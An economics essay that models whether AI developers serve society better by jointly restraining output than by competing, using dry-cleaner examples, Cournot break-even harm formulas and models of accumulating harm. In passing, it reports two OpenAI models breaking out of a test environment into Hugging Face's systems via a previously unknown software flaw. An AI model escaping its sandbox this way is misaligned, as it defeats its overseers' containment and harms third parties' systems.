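# Would AI developers serve society better by jointly restraining output than by competing?

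## What does it mean for AI developers to restrain output together?

An output restraint among AI developers is an agreement to supply less AI, release it later or develop it more slowly than each company would alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for companies in democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of progress. Within a week, paying subscribers had sued four developers over what they allege is an illegal agreement.

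Economists usually consider it harmful when competitors agree to produce less. A simpler trade than AI helps show why, and what could change that judgment.

### Two dry cleaners

A town has two dry cleaners. Cleaning a coat costs either shop $8. The keenest customer would pay $20, the next a little less, and so on down to the 120th, who would pay only the $8 that the job costs. The more coats the shops take in, the lower the price must go to attract the last customer. If each owner chooses a quantity with an eye only to that shop's profit, the two shops together clean 80 coats a day at $12 each. (These figures are an illustration. They come from the textbook model of Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses a quantity and the total sets the price.)

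A customer who would have paid $17 and pays $12 is $5 better off. Consumer surplus is the sum of such gains over all customers, here $320 a day. The shops make $4 on each of 80 coats, so their profit is also $320.

Now the owners agree to act together and maximise their joint profit, which makes them a cartel. They cut the total to 60 coats and charge $14. Profit goes up by $40 and consumer surplus goes down by $140. The missing $100 is deadweight loss: twenty coats that customers valued at more than $8 stay dirty, and nobody pockets the difference. (Even the competing shops leave some deadweight loss behind, since it would be worth cleaning all 120.)

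Now suppose that cleaning each coat sends solvent fumes into the street. The neighbours neither buy nor sell the cleaning, so the cost they bear is an externality. Total welfare is then consumer surplus plus profit minus that cost.

| Illustration, per day | Competing shops | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Coats cleaned | 80 | 60 |
| Consumer surplus | $320 | $180 |
| Profit | $320 | $360 |
| Total welfare without fumes | $640 | $540 |
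| Total welfare if fumes cost $2 a coat | $480 | $420 |
| Total welfare if fumes cost $6 a coat | $160 | $180 |

If pollution does $2 of harm per coat, the cartel still leaves the town worse off than competition would. At $6 per coat, the cartel leaves the town $20 better off, because the customers still lose $140 but the neighbours gain $120 and the owners gain $40. The owners cut output only to raise the price, and the cleaner air was a side effect.

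### Safety as a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) gave an early statement of the parallel problem in AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They note that the harms of AI often fall on people who are not customers. For example, a court system may buy software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but the defendant suffers if the software is biased. Developers therefore have too little reason to invest in preventing such harms, and competition can weaken that reason further.

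Askell and colleagues argue that if coming first with a new kind of system is worth more than coming second, a company can improve its expected place by spending less on safety testing and so moving faster. Its rivals then have reason to cut their own testing to catch up. Once all have done so, their relative positions are roughly unchanged, but every system is riskier. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, yet each believes it would gain by defecting. Drug companies also gain from being early but do not race to the bottom, probably because regulation, liability and market pressure already penalize them for unsafe products.

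The incentive can be written down. Let *p* be the probability that a company assigns to its rival cooperating, that is, keeping up an acceptable level of safety investment. Let *a* be the company's payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects while the rival cooperates, and *d* if both defect. Cooperation is then rational when

*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

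More trust raises *p*, which can be enough if cooperating is the better reply to a cooperative rival. But if defection pays more whatever the rival does (*c* greater than *a*, and *d* greater than *b*), no value of *p* satisfies the condition. Cooperation then requires different payoffs, created by a fine for cutting corners, for example, or by the prospect of retaliation if the companies meet repeatedly. The analysis also assumes that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that this may be false, because a late entrant can learn from the front-runner's research and mistakes.

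The fact that AI developers would all like to escape a contest isn't evidence that society should let them. Companies in a price war also face a collective action problem, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. The case for letting developers restrain output together has to rest on the harm their contest does to outsiders.

Agreeing on safety also differs from agreeing to restrain output. Companies that agree on a level of safety investment can still compete in research, as Askell and colleagues point out. Most cooperation on AI safety is of this kind. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, shared incident reports and pooled computing power alongside an agreement to pause development when a system breaches certain safety thresholds. Only the pause commits the parties to restrain output, though joint testing may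 also slow a release in practice.

### What counts as output

An AI developer's "output" could mean any of three things, and people who argue about slowing AI often mean different ones.

The closest match to the coats is the amount of use that a developer sells through subscriptions and metered access for businesses. Restraining that volume means serving fewer users or allowing each user less use, and the price rises as it does in the town.

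A developer can also delay the release of a new capability after the model is finished. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks how antitrust law should treat rivals who agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. Governments can also force such delays. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to postpone the full rollout of its GPT-5.6 model and split it into restricted tiers after US officials raised concerns about what it could do.

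Developers can also restrain the speed of research and training. This is the main target of pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, so that safety work can catch up. Pacing in Amodei's sense does not require a halt to training. One form of it concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic imposed this restraint on itself, without an agreement with other developers.

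An agreement on any one of these can leave the others unrestricted. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the developer SpaceXAI, thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If they agreed only to withhold releases, each laboratory could keep training models and use its unreleased model to help develop the next one, and the gap between what the laboratories have and what the public has seen would widen.

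In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One was an internal research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so a pact on release dates would not have restrained it.

A joint limit on sales volume may raise subscription prices without slowing AI progress. Serving fewer users frees computing power, which a developer can use for training. A successful cartel also earns more than its members did as competitors, so they may have more money to compete in research. But if they cut sales so far that profits fall, they would have less.

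Slower research does not limit sales of existing models, and may even increase them for a while. Companies that can no longer outdo each other with better models may compete harder on price, and people use more when prices are lower.

### Harm that stops and harm that stays

The fumes in the town drift away overnight, so if both shops closed, the street would be clean the next morning. This kind of harm is a flow, meaning that it lasts only as long as the output that causes it.

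Solvent that seeps through the floor into the groundwater, by contrast, accumulates into a stock of harm. The amount in people's wells depends on how many coats the shops have ever cleaned and how much of the solvent has since broken down. Closing the shops stops the stock from growing, but the solvent already there fades at its own rate. Cleaning a coat today therefore causes damage for years, and a count of today's damage alone misses most of it.

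AI produces both kinds. If a fraudster uses a chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can stop the scam messages from that source by closing the account. The break-in at Hugging Face was also partly a flow, because Hugging Face contained the intrusion and OpenAI deactivated the prototype.

The clearest case of a lasting harm is losing control of a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or retrain it to weaken its safeguards. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model for public download, about a week after Meta had begun to share them with approved researchers. Meta could not recall the copies. Many developers give up the same control deliberately by releasing weights openly. After a leak or a release, the developer can no longer limit how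 much the model is used, and an agreement to sell fewer subscriptions does not restrict use of the copies.

Techniques spread as well. Rivals learn them from publications and from staff who change jobs, and can also copy them by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Amodei wants stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Copying has mixed effects on welfare because it spreads the benefits of AI along with the dangers.

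Knowledge of how to misuse AI loses its value faster. It includes phrasings that get a model past its safeguards and working methods for breaking into computer systems with AI agents. In the July incident, the OpenAI models found a previously unknown software flaw. Knowing about such a flaw is of little use to an attacker once the software's maker has fixed it and users have installed the fix.

A leaked file, by contrast, never wears out, but the damage it does can decline as defenders learn to block the attacks it makes possible. How quickly this happens depends on the danger. A spam filter can adapt in days, while protection against a new biological weapon may take years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If he is right, a restraint that keeps dangerous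 capability from accumulating could also slow the development of these defences, so it should be judged by its net effect.

### The question, stated exactly

Compared with a race, does joint restraint raise total welfare, for whom, and over what period?

The standard of comparison here is a race, meaning competition in which each developer chooses its own speed or output and ignores the harm that falls on others. A cartel may serve society better than a race and still be much worse than a good law.

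An agreement to restrain output need not be a cartel. Members of a cartel restrain output as much as profit requires, whereas members of a safety agreement might restrain it less, or much more. The cartel is still the natural case to study first, because it involves the least favourable assumption about the companies' motives. If restraint for profit can serve society better than a race, then restraint for safety could do at least as well, provided the members judge the harm correctly. Askell and colleagues likewise treat companies as if they were motivated only by profit, though they say they do not find this plausible.

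The word "collusion" can also mislead by suggesting a different antitrust concern, pricing software that leads competing sellers to charge similar prices. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) rightly treats that as a separate issue from the alleged coordination among AI developers. The concern here is those developers' agreements about their own output.

"For whom" matters because total welfare adds up everyone's dollars regardless of who holds them. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit pay for chatbots and allege that a slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They could be right even if restraint left the world better off, just as the dry cleaners' customers lose in every version of the story. Some people who lose from delay would never appear in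 such a lawsuit, such as those who die before a cure arrives. Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

The period over which a restraint is judged matters because its gains can arrive later than its losses. Users give up something from the first day. If the harm is a flow, outsiders also benefit from the first day, so one year is enough to judge the restraint. If the harm is a stock, the benefit to outsiders grows slowly as the stock falls below the level it would otherwise have reached, so the same restraint can look like a loss after one year and a large gain after thirty.

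## When can a cartel do better than competition in a market that causes harm?

Suppose for now that the harm is a flow, like the fumes from the dry cleaners. Market power leads sellers to supply too little, because each knows that selling more lowers the price, while not having to pay for the harm they cause others leads them to supply too much. These two distortions partly cancel, so removing only one can leave society worse off than leaving both in place.

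### An old argument about taxes and mines

The argument began as a warning about pollution taxes. In the 1920s Arthur Pigou proposed that polluters pay a tax on each unit they produce, equal to the damage it does. In 1969 James Buchanan objected that such a tax is safe only in a competitive industry. A monopolist already sells its customers less than it should, and the tax makes it sell even less. If the pollution is mild, the customers lose more than the neighbours gain. *Two Wrongs Can Sometimes Make a Right*, a working paper on the oil market, also credits Buchanan with the converse point, that market power may offset some of the overproduction that results when producers don't pay for the harm they cause.

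Barnett (1980), in *The Pigouvian tax rule under monopoly*, worked out the right tax for a monopolist. It is lower than the damage, and the gap widens as the monopolist's price rises further above its cost. Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, qualified Buchanan's conclusion, finding that an ordinary pollution tax may still be useful under monopoly if market power distorts output only slightly.

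Similarly, Solow (1974) says in *La economía de los recursos o los recursos de la economía*, the Spanish edition of a lecture, that a monopolist will generally exhaust a mine more slowly than competitors facing the same demand. Monopoly therefore tends to serve conservationists, who want the ore to last longer. A mine owner can sell a tonne of ore now or leave it in the ground, and waiting pays only if the profit on that tonne grows at least as fast as money in the bank. In a competitive industry, the price minus the cost of extraction therefore has to rise at the rate of interest. A monopolist considers how much one more tonne adds to its total profit, allowing for the lower price on all the rest.

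Solow's "generally" leaves out some conditions, as Stiglitz (1976) pointed out in *Monopoly and the Rate of Extraction of Exhaustible Resources*. If extraction costs nothing and buyers are equally sensitive to price in every period, a monopolist empties the mine at the same speed as competitors would. It extracts more slowly than they would only if buyers will become more sensitive to price over time.

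AI also differs from ore. The amount of ore is fixed, so a mining monopolist mostly changes when people use it. AI services do not come from a fixed stock, so a cartel that sells fewer of them this year is not saving them for next year.

### The break-even harm

In the example of the town's two dry cleaners, the cartel does worse than competition when each coat causes $2 of harm and better when each causes $6. The same textbook model gives the exact level of harm above which a cartel does better, for any number of firms. The figures that follow illustrate the model and are not estimates for AI.

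Suppose N identical developers each choose a quantity, and Q is the total. With suitable units, the margin (price minus unit cost) is 1 − Q. The customer willing to pay the most would then pay 1 above cost, and customers would buy 1 unit in total if the price equaled the cost. (In the town, the unit of price was $12 and the unit of quantity was 120 coats.) Each unit of output does harm *d* to outsiders.

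A competing developer that sells *q* units earns *q*(1 − Q). If it sells slightly more, it earns the margin 1 − Q on the extra output but depresses the margin on the *q* units it was selling anyway. It stops expanding when the two effects balance, at *q* = 1 − Q. Since all N developers do the same, total output is

Q = N/(N + 1).

A cartel chooses total output Q to maximise its profit, Q(1 − Q), which gives Q = 1/2. Society gains from another unit as long as its value above cost, 1 − Q, exceeds the harm it causes, *d*, so the best output for society is 1 − *d*.

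To compare competition with the cartel, look at the units that the cartel cuts. The last unit sold under competition was worth 1/(N + 1) above cost to its buyer, and the most valuable of the units cut was worth 1/2. Demand is a straight line, so the average is halfway between them. The cartel raises total welfare if and only if each of those units did more harm than it was worth on average:

*d* > (N + 3) / (4(N + 1)).

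With four developers, the number that subscribers sued in September, the sums are as follows.

| Illustration, N = 4 | Competition | Cartel | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Margin per unit | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Users' surplus | 0.32 | 0.125 | −0.195 |
| Developers' profit | 0.16 | 0.25 | +0.09 |
| Welfare before harm | 0.48 | 0.375 | −0.105 |

Compared with competition, the cartel leaves users and developers together worse off by 0.105 but cuts harmful output by 0.3 units. The two do equally well when each unit causes 0.105/0.3 = 0.35 of harm, which is 35% of the most any customer would pay above cost.

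The cartel does better than four competing developers only once *d* passes 0.35. The competitors already produce too much once *d* passes 0.2, but between 0.2 and 0.35 the cartel underproduces by more than they overproduce. The cartel sells half a unit whatever the value of *d*, because it ignores the harm when choosing its output. That amount happens to be right when *d* is 0.5 and is too much when *d* is higher.

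The threshold falls as the number of competitors rises. It is 0.417 for two firms (equivalent to $5 a coat in the town), 0.35 for four, and close to 0.25 for very many. With more competitors, output is higher to begin with, so the cartel cuts more units that buyers hardly valued. The threshold is 0.25 even with two firms if they sell interchangeable products and compete on price, because each undercuts the other until the price just covers cost. *Environmental Policy under Imperfect Competition* (Requate 2005) surveys this market structure and others.

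The same numbers reproduce Buchanan's warning. At the break-even harm of 0.35, a tax of 0.35 per unit cuts the cartel's output from 0.5 to 0.325 and total welfare from 0.2 to about 0.16, even with the tax revenue counted as a gain. The ideal policy here is a subsidy of 0.3 per unit, which would raise the cartel's output to the best level of 0.65.

### Who pays for the restraint

In the example, users lose 0.195 at every level of harm. Most of this loss, 0.15, is a transfer to the developers, because users who keep buying pay 0.3 more on each of 0.5 units. Users who stop buying because of the higher price lose the remaining 0.045. The developers gain the 0.15 but lose the 0.06 they used to earn on sales they no longer make, so they end up 0.09 ahead.

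If *d* is 0.5, outsiders gain 0.15 and society as a whole gains 0.045. In principle, developers and outsiders could together compensate the users and still be better off, but the developers' gain of 0.09 would not be enough on its own, and outsiders have no practical way to pay. Some people both gain and lose, so a person who pays for a chatbot and also receives fewer AI-written scam calls may end up better or worse off.

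### How the result depends on the assumptions

Because developers differ in cost, a cartel could save money by leaving production to the cheaper ones. Suppose that two of the four developers have unit costs 0.1 higher than the others. They would still make over a third of the output under competition, and a cartel that left all production to the other two would lower the break-even harm from 0.35 to about 0.26. The costlier developers would have to agree to shut down, presumably for a payment. A developer may also have low costs because it spends little on safety. If moving production to such developers raised the harm per unit by 60%, the cartel's cut in output from 0.8 to 0.5 would not reduce total harm.

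Ending rivalry might also change the harm per unit. The working paper *AI, Antitrust & Privacy* argues that more competition can make things worse when the market rewards companies for surveillance and manipulation. A cartel in such a market might do less harm per unit, which would make the case for it stronger than the formula implies. But if developers had been competing to offer the safest product, ending that competition would have the opposite effect.

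Whatever the shape of demand, the break-even harm lies between the two margins, 0.2 and 0.5 in the example, because buyers valued the lost units at between the competitive price and the cartel price. A straight demand line puts it halfway between the margins. If AI has a few very valuable uses and many casual ones, more of the lost units were valued close to the competitive price, and the break-even harm is lower.

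This reasoning assumes that the least valuable uses disappear first. A price increase has roughly that effect, but a delay or a cap on everybody's use does not. If the developers cut each customer's use by the same proportion, reducing the total from 0.8 to 0.5, they cut valuable uses along with trivial ones. The average unit lost is then worth 0.6 above cost, so the harm per unit has to exceed 0.6 instead of 0.35 for the restraint to benefit society.

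The formula also treats every unit as equally harmful. In practice a student may cancel a subscription when the price goes up, whereas a fraudster who makes thousands of dollars with the same model will not. If misusers are the customers least sensitive to price, a cartel gets rid of mostly harmless use. It would avoid much less harm than the fall in output suggests. This seems to me the most serious weakness in applying the argument to AI, since

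 developers can screen for misuse directly without charging everybody else more.

A single price for all customers is another simplification, because developers already sell free, cheap and expensive tiers. If a cartel could charge each customer exactly what the service is worth to that customer, it would serve everyone who could cover the cost. Output would rise to 1, above the competitive 0.8, with more harm and no surplus left for users. Real price discrimination is less precise, but it works in the same direction. *Environmental Policy in General Equilibrium under Market Power and Price Discrimination* (2025) gives conditions under which charging households and industry different prices offsets part of the welfare loss that market power causes by reducing output. The same effect would weaken a cartel's restraint on output.

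Customers may also turn to a supplier outside the agreement. Hart (2022) modelled an oil monopolist that competes with suppliers of coal and renewable energy, and found that the monopolist's market power may raise emissions in the long run. Higher oil prices encourage the early burning of coal that would otherwise have stayed in the ground. A cartel of careful AI developers could likewise send customers to careless ones.

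Innovation can change the result more than any other factor. Suppose rivalry leads to a better product, so that the keenest customer would pay 1.1 above cost instead of 1, while the cartel's product stays the same. The break-even harm rises from 0.35 to 0.54. If instead the cartel spends its extra profit on research and makes the same improvement while the competitors make none, the break-even harm falls to about 0.11. A 10% difference in quality matters more than the difference between two competitors and infinitely many. Both figures assume that a better product does no more harm per unit, which is doubtful for AI, because a more capable model may also be more dangerous.

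### What dearer AI costs the rest of the economy

Many of the developers' customers are businesses that use AI to make something else, so a higher price for AI also affects other people. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) examines these effects in a model of a country that imports AI from a single foreign supplier. Firms in one sector can adopt AI. The other sector, which might include teaching and care, has to absorb the workers AI replaces.

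The supplier charges a usage fee for each unit and an access fee for each firm. The usage fee raises the adopting firms' costs, and because they add a percentage markup, their customers pay more than the fee itself. The access fee makes it more expensive to be in business at all, so fewer firms enter and customers have fewer varieties to choose from. The ratio of welfare with AI to welfare without it is the product of three terms:

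(c₀/c₁)^α × (F/(F + φ))^(α/(σ − 1)) × (Y₁/Y₀).

Here c₀ and c₁ are the adopting firms' unit costs without and with AI, and Y₀ and Y₁ are national income without and with it. F is a fixed licence fee that each firm pays at home, and φ is the access fee. α is the share of household spending that goes to the adopting sector, and σ measures how readily customers switch between its varieties. A higher usage fee raises c₁, which reduces the gain in the first term. A higher access fee reduces the second term. Both fees go abroad, which reduces the third term.

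In Athey and Scott Morton's model, cheap AI displaces some workers into the other sector, where the crowding pushes down wages. Each firm either adopts AI or does not, so a slightly higher fee brings back no jobs. In a standard model, a higher price for AI would help these workers because employers would hire some of them back. Here, displaced workers can face higher prices as well as lower wages, which Athey and Scott Morton call a "double harm". A monopolist will typically raise its fees until firms are only just willing to keep using AI, and if the government caps one fee, the monopolist raises the other.

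The result can fail if the absorbing sector needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions, because unskilled wages may then rise with the fees. Athey and Scott Morton also acknowledge that limiting developers' profits too tightly could weaken their incentive to innovate. Their model has one supplier instead of a cartel, but a cartel that maximised joint profit would face the same choice of fees. The model leaves out misuse, so it covers only the losses from restraint. It suggests that the loss of 0.105 in the simple example is too small for an economy in which AI is an input to many other products.

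The result also depends on who owns the developers. In the example, their extra profit of 0.09 counted as a gain to society. A country that imports all its AI receives none of that profit, so its loss is the full 0.195 that users lose. Even if all the avoided harm would have occurred in that country, restraint would benefit it only if *d* were above 0.65. The same agreement could therefore benefit the world as a whole while hurting many countries.

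In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) study how an AI developer should set its price if it cares about society as well as profit. Using US data, they conclude that a developer concerned with overall welfare should charge closer to marginal cost, because the efficiency gains outweigh the distributional concerns. A developer concerned mainly with stable employment should temporarily charge more than the profit-maximising price. That advice assumes that higher prices slow job losses. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, they do so only if they are high enough to stop firms from adopting AI in the first place. By their reasoning, jointly delaying the release of a new capability could postpone job losses, while jointly raising the price of models already in use would mostly make things more expensive.

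## What changes when the harm accumulates?

A single number is enough to describe harm that is a flow. If AI use instead adds to a stock of harm, the harm from one more unit of output depends on how long the addition lasts and how much weight people give to the years in which it does damage. Either factor can determine whether a cartel serves society better than competition.

No published model appears to compare a race with a cartel when AI deployments add to a lasting stock of misuse or diffused capability, though some come close. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competition with joint profit maximisation, but it studies when firms deploy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms whose capabilities accumulate, but the danger is a disaster that would also end the firms' own profits. Environmental economists have studied oligopolies with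 accumulating pollution since the 1990s. The argument here applies their theory to AI, so it holds only to the extent that misuse capacity builds up and fades the way pollution does.

### The stock and the firms

Let S be the stock of harm. Each unit of output adds one unit to it, and each year a fraction δ of the stock fades. The stock therefore changes each year by

Q − δS.

*Efficiency Inducing Taxation for Polluting Oligopolists* (Benchekroun and Long, 1997) uses the same equation for pollution. We also assume that each unit of stock does *h* of damage a year, all of it to outsiders, so total damage is *h*S a year.

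The stock stops growing when additions equal decay, at the steady state S = Q/δ. If a tenth of the stock fades each year and the industry sells 0.8 units a year, the stock settles at 8. Starting from zero, it takes about seven years to get halfway there and 23 years to get nine-tenths of the way.

A firm that bears none of the damage has no reason to consider how much pollution has accumulated. Lambertini and Leitmann (2011) show in *Market Power, Resource Extraction and Pollution* that one more unit of pollution, at any date, costs such a firm no future profit. The firms therefore repeat the one-period Cournot output forever and spend nothing on cleaner production. Total output stays at N/(N + 1) under competition and at 1/2 under a cartel, just as when the harm was a flow.

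The equation suits some AI harms better than others. The scam skills and attack methods that people learn from AI services may grow roughly in line with sales. But the theft of a model's weights is a single event, and a developer that sells 40% less is not 40% less likely to have its weights stolen. For such harms, Q has to mean the number of dangerous capabilities that developers build or release, and selling fewer subscriptions would do little to prevent the harm.

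### A published answer that does not hold

Economists have already made this comparison for polluting firms. Lambertini and Mantovani (2008), in *Collusion Helps Abate Environmental Externalities*, take N identical firms, a straight demand line and the same stock equation. Damage has one part that is proportional to current output and another that grows with the square of the stock. They look for a Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's output depends only on the current state (here, the amount of pollution) and no firm gains by changing its rule. They then compare welfare in the steady state and conclude that a cartel does better than competition whenever

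N > 1 + 2δ/ρ,

where ρ is the discount rate. If pollution fades slowly enough (δ no more than half of ρ), they conclude that a cartel is better for any number of competitors from two upwards.

The condition cannot be right as stated, because it leaves out the damage. When it holds, the cartel produces less than the competitors do in their steady state, and the competitors already produce less than the amount at which price equals cost. If the pollution were harmless, the cartel's lower output could only reduce welfare, yet the cartel would still count as better under this condition.

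The first problem is the choice of equilibrium. The equations have two solutions. In one, the firms ignore the stock of pollution and produce the ordinary Cournot output. Lambertini and Mantovani set this solution aside "for obvious reasons". In the one they keep, each firm produces more when there is more pollution, although pollution does not increase its profit. The stock then never settles, because if it rises slightly above the steady state, output rises by more than the extra decay and the stock keeps growing.

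Their intuition that a cartel reduces pollution while raising the price still holds. But the comparison has to use the solution they discarded, and under that solution the result depends heavily on the size of the damage.

### What one more unit costs

If developers permanently sell one more unit a year, the stock eventually rises by 1/δ, which raises damage by *h*/δ in every later year. Steady-state welfare is user benefit plus profit minus damage in one year, measured once the stock has settled, so the damage from each extra unit of annual output reduces it by *h*/δ.

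Discounted welfare adds up the same sum over all years from today, with later years counting for less. Take a single unit sold now. After *t* years the share e^(−δt) of its contribution to the stock is left, doing damage of *h*e^(−δt) a year. Discounting at rate *r* gives that year a weight of e^(−rt). The sum over all future years is the marginal harm:

m = *h*/(r + δ).

Benchekroun and Long derive the rule for the best output from the same sum. In the best steady state, the price buyers would pay for the last unit equals its production cost plus the present value of all the damage it will do.

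The two costs differ only in the discount rate. They are equal at *r* = 0, so ranking two policies by steady-state welfare amounts to ranking them by discounted welfare with almost no discounting. Either cost can replace *d* in the break-even formula for harm that does not last. With four developers, the cartel does better than competition once the cost of a unit exceeds 0.35.

### One set of facts, two verdicts

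Suppose that a tenth of the stock fades each year, the discount rate is 5%, and each unit of stock does damage of 0.05 a year. These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates for AI. The harm from one more unit of output then lowers steady-state welfare by 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 but discounted welfare by only 0.05/0.15 = 0.333. The break-even value of 0.35 lies between them.

| Illustration: N = 4, δ = 0.1, r = 0.05, h = 0.05 | Competition | Cartel |
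|---|---|---|
| Output per year | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Welfare before harm | 0.48 | 0.375 |
| Stock in the steady state | 8 | 5 |
| Damage per year in the steady state | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| **Steady-state welfare** | 0.08 | 0.125 |
| Discounted harm from a year's output (m × Q) | 0.267 | 0.167 |
| **Discounted welfare per period** | 0.213 | 0.208 |

By steady-state welfare the cartel is more than half as good again as competition. By discounted welfare it is slightly worse. (The discounted figures start from a stock of zero. If there is already a stock, its damage lowers both of them by the same amount, so the ranking does not change.)

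The reason is timing. The cartel costs users and developers together 0.105 in every year, while the gain to outsiders builds up slowly. After *t* years the cartel has reduced annual damage by

0.15 × (1 − e^(−0.1t)).

This passes 0.105 after 12 years, and every year from then on is better under the cartel, eventually by 0.045 a year. Without discounting, the later gains make up for the early losses after about 32 years. With a 5% discount rate, they never quite do, because the losses are worth 2.1 today and the gains 2.0.

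At any discount rate below about 4.3%, the cartel does better on both measures. The rate of decay matters as much. With *h* and *r* unchanged, the two measures give different results only if the stock, left alone, would halve in between five and seven and a half years. Competition does better on both measures if the stock halves faster than that, and the cartel does if it halves more slowly. The example therefore falls within a fairly narrow range. An attack method that loses half its use within a year has a marginal harm of only about 0.07, and a cartel would be a poor way to deal with it.

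### The path and the people at the end of it

Steady-state welfare leaves out the years before the stock settles. By this measure, a policy that made everyone worse off for 30 years would still rank higher if every year after that were a little better. The measure also depends on the market staying the same long enough for the stock to settle. In the example, the stock would still be a tenth short of its final level after 23 years of constant demand, constant harm and the same four developers, and few people would trust a forecast of the AI market even eight years ahead.

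Discounted welfare includes the path but gives little weight to people who live later. At a discount rate of 5%, damage 50 years from now counts for 8% of the same damage today, and at 1% it counts for 61%. With a rate of 1% and everything else the same, the marginal harm rises to 0.45, and welfare is 0.148 under the cartel and 0.116 under competition.

There are decent reasons to discount future harm. People in the future may be richer, so losing a dollar would matter less to them, and they might not exist at all. Neither reason implies that their welfare matters less because it comes later. The first also applies better to money stolen in a fraud than to deaths in an epidemic. Lambertini and Leitmann mention that economists still disagree about how low a discount rate to apply to future generations. In one of their models, they give natural resources left in the ground the same weight as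 profit and consumer surplus, out of concern for future people.

It seems better to compare discounted welfare using a low discount rate, and to defend that rate openly, than to compare steady states. A steady-state comparison also depends on a discount rate, which it implicitly sets to zero.

A low rate does not always strengthen the case for restraint, though. The model counts the benefit of using AI only in the year of use. If a researcher uses AI to find a drug, people benefit for decades, and restraint that slows the build-up of harm also slows the build-up of these lasting benefits. Suppose each unit of output also left behind a benefit worth 0.02 a year that faded at the same rate as the harm. The net damage would be 0.03 instead of 0.05, and the lasting effects of each unit would reduce steady-state welfare by 0.3 instead of 0.5. Competition would then do better than restraint on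 both measures.

Reducing output does not always raise steady-state welfare either. In Lambertini and Leitmann's model, a government sets the pollution tax that maximises steady-state welfare. If the market is large enough, that tax is negative, meaning the government subsidises the firms. This leads to more pollution than there would be without the policy, but consumers' gain from the extra output exceeds the harm from the extra pollution.

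### When nothing fades

Some diffusion, such as the release of a model's weights, is irreversible, so δ is zero or close to it. If δ is zero, the stock grows every year that output continues, so there is no steady state to compare. As δ approaches zero, the steady-state cost *h*/δ grows without limit, so by that measure even a trivial harm would justify banning all output.

Competition and the cartel can still be compared on discounted welfare, because *m* becomes *h*/*r*. With a discount rate *r* of 5% and four developers, the cartel does better than competition if *h* is above 0.0175. At the example's value of 0.05, *m* is 1, the most any buyer would pay above cost. Discounted welfare is then −0.32 under competition and −0.125 under the cartel, so the cartel does less damage, but society would be better off with no output at all.

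If accumulated harm doesn't decay, restraint delays it. Competing developers add 0.8 units a year and a cartel adds 0.5, so the stock of harm reaches 8 units after 10 years under competition and after 16 under a cartel. Unless output stops, the stock eventually passes every level, whatever the developers agree. In many real cases, though, the stock has a ceiling, because once everyone who wants to misuse a capability has it, further copies add little harm. The final amount of harm is then the same with or without restraint.

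A capability can also spread without help from the developers who agreed to withhold it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown) describes how training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper over time, as chips fall in price and algorithms use them more efficiently. More and more developers can therefore reach that level on their own. If four developers withhold a capability that a dozen others will be able to build in three years, their agreement delays its spread by three years at most.

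### What delay is worth

Postponing a permanent harm by three years avoids three years of it. At a 5% discount rate, that is about 14% of the harm's present value, but society also loses three years of benefit. Whether the delay is worth more than this depends mainly on whether defences improve in the meantime.

Decay and improving defences both reduce the damage that an old release still does, but only improving defences make a delayed release safer. Suppose that people forget attack methods at 10% a year while defences stay the same. A method released in 2030 then does as much harm over its lifetime as one released in 2027, only later. If defences improve, the method released in 2030 meets better-protected targets and does less harm from the start.

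A small calculation shows how much the speed of improvement matters. Suppose that a release cannot be undone and brings users a benefit *b* every year from then on. It also does harm every year. That harm would be *h*₀ a year if the release happened today, and it falls at rate *g* as defences improve, whether or not the release has happened. Each year of waiting avoids that year's harm and gives up that year's benefit, so the best date is when the two are equal:

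T = ln(*h*₀/*b*)/*g*.

If the harm starts at twice the benefit and defences improve by 20% a year, the best delay is about three and a half years. If they improve by 2% a year, the best delay is almost 35 years, and the case for releasing after that long is hard to distinguish from the case for a ban. If the harm starts below the benefit, there is no reason to wait, even though waiting would make the release safer.

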